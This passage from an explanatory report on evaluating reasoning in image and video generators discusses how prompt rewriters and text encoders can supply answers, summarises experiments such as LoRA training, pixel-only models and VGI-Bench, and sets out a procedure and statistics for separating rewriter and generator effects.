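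The label "with prompt enhancement" doesn't identify the rewriter, and the choice of rewriter can affect the score. Zhang and colleagues compared nine rewriters with the same generator and found a difference of 6.21 points between the weakest and the strongest. That is more than the gap between second and seventh place among the eight other systems in their table.

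## What can generators do when no language model supplies the answer?

Researchers disagree about how much image and video generators can work out on their own. Chu and colleagues think that current generators mainly render what a language model has already solved, because deleting the answers from the prompts reduced accuracy to almost zero. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that video generators do reason while turning noise into a video. Both views may be partly right, because the evidence for rendering comes mostly from written answers, while the evidence for reasoning comes mostly from tasks about space and motion, such as mazes.

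### Training image editors to write the answers

A generator that fails a task may only lack training on it. To check this, Chu and colleagues trained four open image editors on their printed cards. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. For each task, they trained one LoRA on pairs of pictures showing a card with an empty answer box and the same card with the answer written in. Each training run had 2,500 updates, and errors inside the answer box counted more than errors elsewhere.

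All four editors had scored zero on every task before this training. The table shows their accuracy afterwards, in percent. All the items were new to the editors except those in the last column.

| Image editor | Copy | Instruction (trained rules) | Context | Visual | Arithmetic | Arithmetic (training items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 79.5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| FLUX.3-klein | 92.5 | 81.7 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
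| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 91.5 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 81.0 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

On Factual, every editor scored zero, even on the questions it had trained on.

The editors learned to copy strings they had never seen, so they could read the card and write in the box. They did not learn to do sums or recall facts. Even on the training items, each of which they had seen about 19 times with the answer, they got at most 2% right. A model that had memorised the finished cards would have passed these items, so the problem was not just a failure to apply what they had learned to new questions.

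FLUX.3-klein learned more than copying. It wrote new words backwards 92% of the time, which requires rearranging the letters. But it never succeeded when the card asked for a word without its first letter, a rule that was not in the training. It seems to have learned particular operations on visible letters. Its text encoder also reads the card, so the generator may not have done all of this itself.

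The unified model BAGEL gave a similar result. Its text module correctly answered 82.9% of 450 items in text. Training the generation module, alone or together with the text module, to write the answers on the cards left accuracy between 0% and 1.8%. The same training raised its accuracy at drawing supplied answers from 46.7% to 59.6%.

These experiments are good evidence about what the generators can do now, but weaker evidence about what they could learn. A LoRA changes a network only slightly, and 2,500 updates is a short training run. Chu and colleagues report the same pattern with more data, with larger LoRAs and with LoRAs on the text encoder, but they don't give the scores. The training also required the editors to produce each answer in a single picture, without intermediate steps. The team's later experiments show that this is a severe handicap.

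### What Veo 3 could and could not do

In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, from geometry to reading charts. Five experts chose the cases and wrote prompts whose wording avoided hinting at the answer. Veo 3 made six eight-second videos for each prompt, and the researchers judged how clearly and correctly the videos showed the solution. They also turned the cases into a benchmark called MME-CoF.

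| Kind of task | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detail | Finding distinct objects and keeping their appearance steady | Small or partly hidden objects and cluttered scenes |
| Tracing a path | Some short paths with few branches | Long paths with many branches, abstract movement rules, and picking up and placing a named object |
| Space in real scenes | Simple layouts | Depth and complex changes of viewpoint |
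| Three-dimensional geometry | Some basic transformations | Complex transformations, which often produced misaligned or self-intersecting shapes |

Across the categories, Veo 3 did best when it had to keep a scene coherent for a short time and make objects move plausibly. It did worst on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometric constraints and abstract logic. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models cannot yet reason reliably on their own but could be useful alongside dedicated reasoning models.

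Chu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that video models act more like renderers paired with text models. The failures fit that description better than the successes do, because the models found short paths through a picture that the prompts did not describe. Veo 3 also solved many small mazes in the tests by Wiedemer and colleagues, although they allowed it ten attempts per maze.

The study doesn't show how common such successes are, because the experts hand-picked a few representative cases for each category. A rewriter inside Veo may also have contributed to some of the successes. The results still suggest that Veo 3 had a real ability to solve spatial problems, but only short and simple ones.

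### Where solutions form in a video generator

Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that video models reason from frame to frame, much as a language model reasons from sentence to sentence, and called this "chain-of-frames". Wang and colleagues found that solutions form over the denoising steps instead. The generator revises all the frames together at each step, so when it solves a maze, the end of the path can appear as early as the beginning.

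To see the solutions forming, they converted the model's unfinished work into viewable videos. At each step, these flow-matching generators hold a blend x_s of video and noise, in which s is the share of noise. The network estimates v, the direction from the clean video to the noise. Subtracting s·v from the blend leaves x̂₀, an estimate of the clean video:

x̂₀ = x_s − s·v

This estimate is the model's current guess at the finished video. In one maze, the early guesses showed a robot taking both an upper and a lower route, and later guesses gradually settled on the lower one. In a rotation task, several orientations of an L-shaped object appeared on top of one another before only one remained. The team inspected 200 examples by hand and found competing solutions of this kind in 72% of them.

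They then replaced all the frames with noise at a single step, which reduced the model's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step lowered the score much less. If the model had worked from frame to frame, noise in one frame should have degraded the frames after it.

However, adding noise to every frame at a step is more severe than adding it to one frame, because it destroys everything the model has produced so far, while noise in one frame leaves the rest of the video intact. The experiment is still fairly good evidence against frame-by-frame reasoning, but any model that builds a video gradually would probably show a large drop after noise at a step.

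The model still scored higher when it produced 17 frames (0.663) than when the team limited it to a single picture (0.581). The team suggests that the model uses the frames as a scratchpad to keep information about the scene.

#### Which models, and was there a rewriter?

The experiments used three open video models, Wan2.1, Wan2.2 and LTX2.3, and versions of them trained further on VBVR, a large collection of abstract visual puzzles. Most of the detailed results come from the VBVR-trained version of Wan2.2. It scored 0.685 on the matching benchmark, compared with 0.371 for the ordinary Wan2.2 and 0.974 for people. It also showed competing solutions much more often than ordinary video models. The findings therefore apply best to a generator trained on puzzles, and less clearly to the video models most people use.

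The paper does not state whether a prompt rewriter was active. Researchers who run open models themselves usually control the text the generator receives, but Wan2.2 has an official prompt extension that the team could have used. A rewriter probably doesn't explain the main results. If it had named the lower route in the prompt, it would be odd for the model to draw both routes first. If the team used the same prompts before and after the puzzle training, the gain from 0.371 to 0.685 must have come from changes to the generator.

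#### Do video models correct their mistakes?

Wang and colleagues also report that models sometimes choose a wrong solution and correct it a few steps later. Such corrections would make the process look more like deliberate problem-solving, but their evidence consists of selected examples.

In a later study, *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted such corrections by comparing the visible solution at successive points during generation. They used 117 test items and four open models, including the puzzle-trained Wan2.2. Their percentages work out to 702 comparisons, in which a wrong solution became right 2 times, a right one became wrong 5 times, and one wrong solution replaced another 95 times. Both corrections happened within the first four of 40 steps.

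These models solved few of the items, so they had little chance to show successful corrections. Still, the count is better evidence than the selected examples, and it suggests that later steps mostly refine an early guess. A generator that found the right path in its first few steps would still deserve credit for solving the maze, but there is little reason to think that current video models routinely check and repair their own solutions.

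### When the prompt contains the whole solution

VGI-Bench has 810 items across 27 visual tasks, such as driving a toy car through a maze, sorting pieces by darkness and untangling cables. Each item starts from a realistic picture, and the system must generate a video that shows a valid process as well as the right result. The main score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video follows the rules. The best system, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100 and completed 14.0% of the items without error. The paper's co-authors, who served as the human comparison, solved 97.1%.

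He et al. then put the full solution in the prompt for seven of the tasks. For one maze, the prompt gave the exact moves: "down, down, right, right, right, down". For a sorting task, it listed each move in order, with the piece and its destination. They tested HunyuanVideo-1.5, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.7.

This is the spatial equivalent of the render test, in which Chu and colleagues gave generators a written answer to draw. He and colleagues describe the gains as limited, whereas almost perfect videos would have meant that the generators had been failing because they couldn't find the solution. Closed systems benefited more than open ones, and HunyuanVideo-1.5 hardly improved. The paper shows the gains only in a chart, without listing the numbers. The gains of up to 22 points in RULER-Bench, described earlier, are only a rough guide, because its tasks and grading were different.

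He and colleagues chose Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.7 partly because both offer prompt enhancement as a setting, since other commercial systems may rewrite prompts invisibly. This suggests some users can control Veo 3.1's rewriter, although the Google Cloud instructions described earlier name only Veo 2.

The result weakens the view that generators are renderers, because a generator that receives six moves can't reliably show a car making them. By the earlier accuracy formula, a system whose language model solves every task scores r, the rate at which its generator can carry out a supplied solution. This rate can be close to 1 for short written answers, but it seems to be much lower for mazes and cables, so a hidden language model could not by itself produce a high score on such tasks.

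It also makes the opposite view harder to test. When a video shows a car driving through a wall, the generator may have failed to find the path, or found it but failed to animate the car. Words may also convey a path poorly, because the generator has to match each "right" or "down" to a particular corridor in the picture. He and colleagues make a similar point about movements that are hard to describe precisely. Drawing the path on the first frame would be a useful additional test, since the generator would only have to follow a visible line.

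#### Training on puzzles

VGI-Bench also shows that further training can help more with spatial tasks than it did with sums on cards. In it, He and colleagues compared the ordinary Wan2.2 with the version trained on about a million VBVR samples. The average score rose from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks closely resembling the training puzzles, from 17.8 to 34.9 on partly similar tasks, and only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks with no counterpart in the training.

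Some of these gains did not come from better problem-solving. On a knot-untying task, the trained model succeeded about as often as before, but its score rose from 0.02 to 0.34 out of 1 because its movements were calmer and broke fewer rules. But gains of this kind can't easily explain why the share of rule-based puzzles completed without any error rose from 1.0% to 17.1%.

The puzzle-trained model had a million training samples, while the image editors had 2,500 updates. This difference is too large to conclude that generators can learn spatial reasoning but not arithmetic. A fair comparison would give the same generator equal amounts of training in each.

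### Models trained only on pixels

Chu and colleagues tested whether a model that reads and writes only pictures can learn to do sums at all. They trained small generators from scratch, with no text encoder and no prompt. The model receives a picture of a printed problem and returns a picture with something added, and a program reads the answer from the pixels.

The team trained some models to write the answer immediately and others to write one step per frame. In frame-by-frame reasoning, the model receives the problem and draws a new picture with the first step written in. It then receives that picture and adds the next step, repeating this until it has written the answer. It has no memory apart from the picture, so any intermediate result it needs later has to be visible there.

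The hardest text task was three-step word problems. A person starts with some objects, and each sentence adds, removes, multiplies or halves them. The test problems were new and used names that the models had not seen in training.

| Model size (parameters) | Steps written frame by frame (%) | Answer written directly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 33 million | 47.8 | 1.1 |
| 130 million | 78.6 | 1.2 |

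All these models received the same number of training updates, so the improvement came from the model's size and from writing out the steps. The rise looks sudden partly because a solution fails if any of its three steps fails. If each step succeeded independently with probability p, the whole solution would succeed with probability p³, and the three scores in the middle column would correspond to per-step success rates of about 33%, 78% and 92%.

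Direct answering sometimes worked. On short arithmetic expressions, the 130-million-parameter model got 33.2% right when it answered in a single picture and 88.3% when it worked frame by frame. Both scores are far above the 0% to 1.5% that the four image editors reached after extra training, though the tests differed.

#### Why pixels are not the obstacle

The editors may have failed to do arithmetic on the cards either because pictures are an unsuitable medium for exact calculation or because training had not taught the editors to calculate. The pixel-only models solved most of the word problems, which they should have failed to do if pictures were the obstacle. No language model could have supplied their answers, because the system contained no text.

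That leaves training as the most likely explanation. Existing generators learn to match pictures to captions, whereas the pixel-only models practised on a constant supply of new problems with working written out by a computer program. The models therefore had plenty of help during training but none during the test.

The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of training. The pixel-only models used small pictures with a fixed font and layout. They also worked directly on pixels, while many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which could make exact symbols harder to handle. Researchers could test for this by giving an existing generator the same step-by-step training for as long as the pixel-only models received it.

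#### Why the result does not apply to commercial systems

The experiment shows that a generator can learn to calculate, but not that the generator in any commercial product has done so. Chu and colleagues' models are small networks trained on a few narrow tasks. They share neither weights nor training data with GPT-Image-2.5 or the Gemini image models, so their success on word problems does not measure what those commercial models can do.

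A vendor could have trained its generator on millions of pictures of worked problems, or on none. The product's pictures might look equally good in either case, since a hidden language model could supply the answers. The pixel-only results therefore can't support a claim that a commercial generator reasons, or a claim that it doesn't. They do rule out the argument that it can't reason because no image generator could.

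### What written questions and spatial tasks can show

A correct written answer is weak evidence about the generator unless the evaluator has controlled the text the generator received. A wrong answer can be more informative. If the generator can copy a string from the card and reliably draw an answer it is given, but fails to write 102 for 17 × 6, it probably did not work out the product.

On spatial tasks, success is usually more informative than failure. A correct path through a maze is good evidence that the generator itself found the path, provided the prompt gave no directions and a strong language model can't solve the maze from the picture. A failed attempt is ambiguous because a generator may be unable to animate the route even when given it in full.

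The same system can score very differently on the two kinds of test. MiniMax-H3 answered only 1.4% of Chu and colleagues' cards without a rewriter, but in VGI-Bench's main comparison of nine video models it had the highest score for rule-based puzzles (50.6) and completed 18.1% of them without error. The prompts also differed, since VGI-Bench's explain the goal and the rules while the cards came with a vague instruction, and the settings that He and colleagues list don't include whether a rewriter was on. Still, a reader who knew only the card result would probably have underestimated what MiniMax-H3 can do with a maze, while the puzzle scores alone might have led them to expect it to manage simple sums.

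Evaluators should therefore report written and spatial results separately instead of averaging them into one reasoning score. Some tasks require both abilities. In Chu and colleagues' Trace Then Sum, for example, a model follows two curves to the numbers at their ends and adds the numbers. An evaluator can grade the tracing and the sum separately, so a generator that follows both curves but adds 4 and 7 wrongly still gets credit for the tracing.

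## How should an evaluation separate the components?

Evaluators who want to know what a generator contributed have to plan for it before the first run. Official guidance from 2026 covers this kind of planning for language models, including *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, a network formed by nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, and to measure sub-components separately if they could confound the result. It calls for the same scoring for every model, but lets evaluators vary the prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

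In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments by March 31, 2026, on a draft of similar practices. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). There seems to be no comparable official guidance for image, video or speech generators, so their evaluators have to adapt these general rules and borrow methods from individual research groups.

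### A procedure

1. State the claim before running anything. A claim about the product needs only the settings that customers use. A claim about the generator needs at least one condition in which no text contains the answer, and a claim about generators as a class needs that condition for several unrelated systems.

2. List every language model in the system, including the text encoder, and find out whether the system checks its own pictures. Chen and colleagues built a loop in which a judge model inspects each picture and returns a critique to the prompt writer if the picture fails, for up to eight rounds. Their trained prompt writer needed 2.31 rounds on average. A user of such a product would see one picture and might take it for the generator's first attempt.

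3. Record the versions and the date, and use the same random seeds in every condition. Vendors can replace a rewriter without renaming the product. Sharing a seed doesn't make two different prompts produce the same picture, but it removes one source of chance differences.

4. Save every rewritten prompt and anything else the rewriter decides. The rewriter built by Zhang and colleagues also chooses the picture's aspect ratio, so switching it off could change the shape of the picture as well as the prompt. With saved prompts, an evaluator can count how often the rewriter supplied the answer, delete the answer from the same text, or give the text to another generator.

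5. Run as many of the conditions in the table below as access allows.

6. Use a judge that does not see the correct answer, and have people check a sample of its decisions.

7. Compare the conditions item by item, because two equal totals can come from different items.

The table uses the chalkboard request about 17 times 6.

| Condition | What the generator receives | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
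| Default settings | Whatever the product sends it | How well the product does |
| Rewriter off | "A teacher writing the answer to 17 times 6" | What the rewriter adds in total |
| Full rewrite | A long description with "17 × 6 = 102" | How well rewriter and generator do together |
| Answer deleted | The same description with "the answer to 17 × 6" | Whether the generator needs the answer |
| Wrong answer | The same description with "17 × 6 = 112" | Whether the generator follows the text or corrects it |
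| Render test | "Write 102 on the chalkboard" | Whether the generator can draw the answer |
| Language-only baseline | Nothing, since a language model answers in text | Whether a language model could have supplied the answer |

The most useful comparison is between the full rewrite and the version without the answer, since they differ in little else. The wrong-answer condition takes little work to add and could provide positive evidence that a generator solves the problem itself. If the prompt gives the wrong product, 112, and the picture shows the correct one, 102, something after the rewriter must have done the multiplication.

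Rewriting is partly random, so a single rewrite per item may be unusually good or bad. *CAPE-T2V* (2026), a study of a rewriter for video, used three rewrites per request and compared the average score of nine videos made from them with that of three videos made without rewriting. Averages can be compared when the numbers of attempts differ, but the share of tasks solved at least once can't, because it rises with more attempts. A system with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve 61% of tasks within nine attempts and 27% within three.

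### Judging the results

The best available method for written answers is to have the judge only transcribe the answer box, as Chu and colleagues did. For videos, the evaluator should also decide in advance which frames count. With its rewriter on, Wan 3.0 had the right answer in the last frame in 83.3% of videos and in at least one of eight frames in 91.7%. With the rewriter off, the figures were 0 and 1.7%, so the choice of rule can determine whether a generator appears to succeed at all.

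Whole scenes are harder to score because the judge needs questions about them. *WorldJen* (2026) tested six video models with and without prompt enhancement and wrote separate questions for each condition, so that a video wouldn't lose points for lacking details its prompt never mentioned. That is a good reason, but it makes the two conditions different tests, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of enhancement. To measure that effect, an evaluator can write the questions once, from the user's original request, and use them for both conditions.

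Automatic judges of visual quality need particular care. When Zhang and colleagues had a model score each picture separately, its scores agreed with people's preferences on only 50.9% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Scoring all the candidates for a request together raised agreement to 59.1%. The pairs came from training runs of one rewriter, so the pictures were probably similar and hard to rank. Chen and colleagues had their judge compare each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

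Requiring several judge calls to agree can also cause an evaluation to miss real events. In one of its tests, *CAPE-T2V* credits a video with an event only if three judge calls all agree that it happened. This guards against false credit, but if a judge recognises a real event 90% of the time and its errors are independent, all three calls will recognise it only 73% of the time. NAAIMES recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample, which would reveal both false credit and missed events.

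### Swapping rewriters between generators

Two products usually differ in both rewriter and generator. A crossed design separates their effects by running every generator with every rewriter on the same items. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of items solved.

| | A's rewriter | B's rewriter | Gain from using A's rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| Generator B | 85 | 70 | 15 |
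| Generator B's lead | 5 | 8 | |

A ranking of the finished products would put A ahead of B by 10 points, 80 to 70. But generator B scores higher than generator A with either rewriter, by 5 points with A's and by 8 with B's.

The generator effect is the average of B's two leads, (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5 points in B's favour. The rewriter effect is the average gain from A's rewriter, (18 + 15)/2 = 16.5 points. Company A's product leads by the difference, 16.5 − 6.5 = 10 points, because its better rewriter more than makes up for its worse generator.

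The interaction is how much the rewriter's effect differs between the generators, here 18 − 15 = 3 points. A small interaction in percentage points is weak evidence that company A tuned its rewriter to its own generator, because generator B already solves 70% of the items with B's rewriter and has less room to improve. Measured in odds, the number of successes per failure, the two gains are almost identical. A's rewriter multiplies generator A's odds by 2.45 (from 62:38 to 80:20) and generator B's by 2.43 (from 70:30 to 85:15).

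If the interaction is large, there may be no single answer to which generator is better. If generator B scored only 75 with A's rewriter, generator A would lead by 5 points with that rewriter but trail by 8 with B's. An average would hide the reversal, so evaluators should publish all four scores.

Zhang and colleagues ran enough combinations for a real example, although they did not analyse it this way.

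| | HunyuanImage's 32B rewriter | Qwen's 397B rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 48.59 | 51.66 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 57.13 | 62.17 |

With their own rewriters, the two systems are 13.6 points apart. The generator effect accounts for 9.5 of those points and the rewriter effect for 4.1. The interaction is 2.0 points. The better product also has the better generator here, but comparing the products would overstate that generator's lead by over 40%.

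It is unclear how often interactions are large enough to matter. *WorldJen* calls enhancement "a difficulty amplifier, not a ranking modifier", but that conclusion rests on 20 prompts and models that all received the same kind of enhancement. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) argues that different image models need different rewriters, partly because developers tune some towards photorealism and others towards illustration. Zhang and colleagues found one pair of generators whose relative ranking depended on whether they received rewritten prompts.

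In speech systems, evaluators can swap the recogniser and keep the same language model. Billa did this with two versions of Whisper, one about six times the size of the other, and accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points on five classification tasks. So most of the differences between pipelines on these tasks probably come from the language model.

A crossed design needs the text from each rewriter and generators that accept outside text without rewriting it again. Even then, if one company's rewriter writes JSON and the other company trained its generator only on prose, a low score may only reflect the mismatch in format. Adding a rewriter that neither company built helps to detect this.

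An evaluator who only wants to compare rewriters may not need a generator. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score the rewritten prompts directly, because video scores mix the rewriter's quality with the generator's behaviour. They report that their scores agree closely with experts' judgements of both the prompts and the videos two generators made from them.

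### How many items are enough?

Using the same items in every condition makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that a generator solves 240 of 300 items with one rewriter and 225 with another, a difference of 5 points. If the two runs used different items, the 95% interval would be about ±6.7 points, and the difference could be due to chance. With the same items, only those on which the results differ matter. If 25 items succeed only with the first rewriter and 10 only with the second, the standard error of the difference is

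√(25 + 10 − (25 − 10)²/300) / 300 = 0.0195

and the interval shrinks to about ±3.8 points. McNemar's statistic is (25 − 10)²/(25 + 10) = 6.4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01.

Estimating an interaction precisely takes far more items than estimating a main effect. With 300 items in each cell of the invented crossed design, and ignoring the gain from pairing, the generator effect would be 6.5 ± 4.8 points and the interaction 3 ± 9.7. Narrowing the interaction's uncertainty to ±3 points would take roughly ten times as many items.

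A score of zero also needs an upper limit. If a generator can solve a share p of such items, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Result | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |

The limit applies to items like those in the test, with the same prompts, and is valid only if the items are independent. Five attempts at each of 60 items don't count as 300 independent items, because a generator that fails an item once will often fail it again. With a fixed budget, new items usually add more information than repeated attempts, but a few repeats are needed to measure how much results vary from run to run.

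Evaluators who test many combinations will find some differences by chance. Comparing seven conditions with a reference on six tasks takes 42 tests, and about two would reach the 5% level even if no condition had an effect. Billa used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings, and resampled items 1,000 times to get intervals. In a crossed design, each resample should keep an item's four results together.

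Another option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the difficulty of each item along with the effects of the systems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends explicit statistical models because common analyses conflate different notions of performance or misestimate uncertainty. NIST tried mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For a crossed design, the mixed model would have terms for the generator, the rewriter, their interaction and the item. It measures effects as changes in the odds of success, so it would show almost no interaction in the invented example.

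### Designing the items

#### Questions that appear only in the picture

A rewriter that receives only text can't answer a question that appears only in the picture. Putting the question there doesn't separate the components if the rewriter also reads the picture, as the rewriters in Chu and colleagues' tests did. Evaluators who run the components themselves can give the rewriter a blank picture and the generator the real one. If a closed system returns its prompts, evaluators can check them for words that appear only in the picture.

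#### Tasks that are hard to put into words

A curve's path across a hidden strip is easier to draw than to describe, but labelling the possible answers can make the right one easy to put into words. Tong and colleagues gave Sora 2 eyeballing puzzles with five labelled options, so a rewriter could easily have passed on each answer as a letter. In Chu and colleagues' Count Then Paint, a model counts the dots in three lettered regions and paints the region with the most, so a rewriter could pass on that answer as a letter too.

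A rewriter can sometimes convey a position in numbers, even without labels. For example, Chen and colleagues' structured prompts contain coordinates for each object. Every "hard to describe" task therefore needs a language-only baseline in which the language model is allowed to answer with coordinates.

#### Answers that depend on exact position

An unlabelled target also makes guessing much harder. If a system has to mark where two lines would meet, to within 1% of the width of a square picture, a random mark succeeds about 0.03% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among five options. A program can measure the distance between the mark and the correct point, so the test doesn't need a judge model. The main risk is that the generator shifts or rescales the whole picture, which would make a correct mark count as wrong. Small reference marks in the corners let the program correct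 for this. A generator may also find the right point but draw imprecisely, so the test should include easier items where it only has to mark a visible dot.

#### Fresh items

Unpublished items can't be in the training data. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private, but a commercial service receives every item the evaluator sends, so a private set may not stay fresh for long. Programs that generate new items on demand avoid this problem. But fresh items, like those with changed numbers in Tong and colleagues' test, rule out only memorised answers.

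Items that language models fail even after several attempts tell an evaluator most about the generator.

### What evaluators can't control

An evaluator can turn off a prompt rewriter but not a text encoder that is itself a language model. With the rewriter off, the evaluator is still testing the encoder and generator together, and should report the result as a test of both. If such a system solves a sum, the encoder may have computed the answer. If it fails, the result applies only to that pair, because another encoder might have passed on the answer in a form the generator could use.

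Unified models have no clear boundary between their components. Turning off thinking mode removes the written reasoning but not the language model, so evaluators should describe the comparison as "with and without written reasoning".

Short prompts can also put a generator at a disadvantage because they are unlike the captions it was trained on. Even long prompts may differ from those captions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.414 between Qwen-Image-2.1's captions and prompts from their largest rewriter, but only 0.032 for prompts from the general-purpose model Qwen-3.8-Max. When a generator fails on an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the cause may be how the prompt is written.

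In *ConceptMix++*, Gan, Tinaz and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this disadvantage by having GPT-4o improve the wording of prompts separately for each of three generators. On the simplest prompts, the improved wording cut DALL-E 3's lead over Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 8.8 percentage points (82.4% against 73.6%) to 0.5 (88.2% against 87.7%). Stable Diffusion may have gained more because OpenAI was already using a language model to rewrite DALL-E 3's prompts. GPT-4o also graded the pictures, so some of the gains may reflect wording that suits the grader.

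The same approach could work for reasoning tasks if the optimiser may change the prompt in any way except by adding the answer. The evaluator would have to check the optimised prompts for answers and give every generator the same number of rounds. Gan and colleagues found that more rounds did not reliably help, possibly because the wording overfitted to particular random seeds. Prompts optimised for DALL-E 3 worked almost as well on Stable Diffusion, so one set of answer-free prompts may be good enough for all generators.

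Budgets limit these comparisons, especially for video. A crossed design might have two generators, 300 items and three conditions (two rewriters and no rewriting). If each generator made nine videos per item for each rewriter and three without rewriting, as in *CAPE-T2V*, the design would need 12,600 videos. At five seconds each, that is 17.5 hours of footage to generate and judge. One video per item for each of the six combinations of generator and condition would need only 1,800. A small pilot can show which conditions differ enough to justify making more videos.

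### What to report

An evaluator could copy the left column of this table and fill in the right. The entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The generator can do short sums without the answer in its prompt |
| System and date | Generator X 2.0, rewriter Y 1.3; September 14, 2026 |
| Language models present | Rewriter that reads text and pictures; text encoder built on a language model |
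| Access | Open weights; all prompts saved |
| Settings | One picture per item; same seed and picture size in all conditions |
| Items | 300 new sums and 50 copying tasks, printed in the picture, unpublished |
| Full rewrite | 240 of 300 correct |
| Rewrites containing the answer | 279 of 300 |
| Answer deleted | 0 of 300 correct (95% upper limit 1%) |
| Rewriter off | Sums 0 of 300; copying 46 of 50 |
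| Render test | 252 of 300 correct |
| Language-only baseline | 285 of 300 correct |
| Judge | Model Z, without the question or answer; agreed with people on 98 of 100 |
| Not controlled | Text encoder; other prompt styles |
| Supported conclusion | X can copy and draw answers but solved none of these sums without being given the result |

For a closed system, evaluators will have to mark several of these fields "unknown" or "not possible". They should still keep the fields in the table, because a reader who finds no entry for the rewriter may assume that the system has none.
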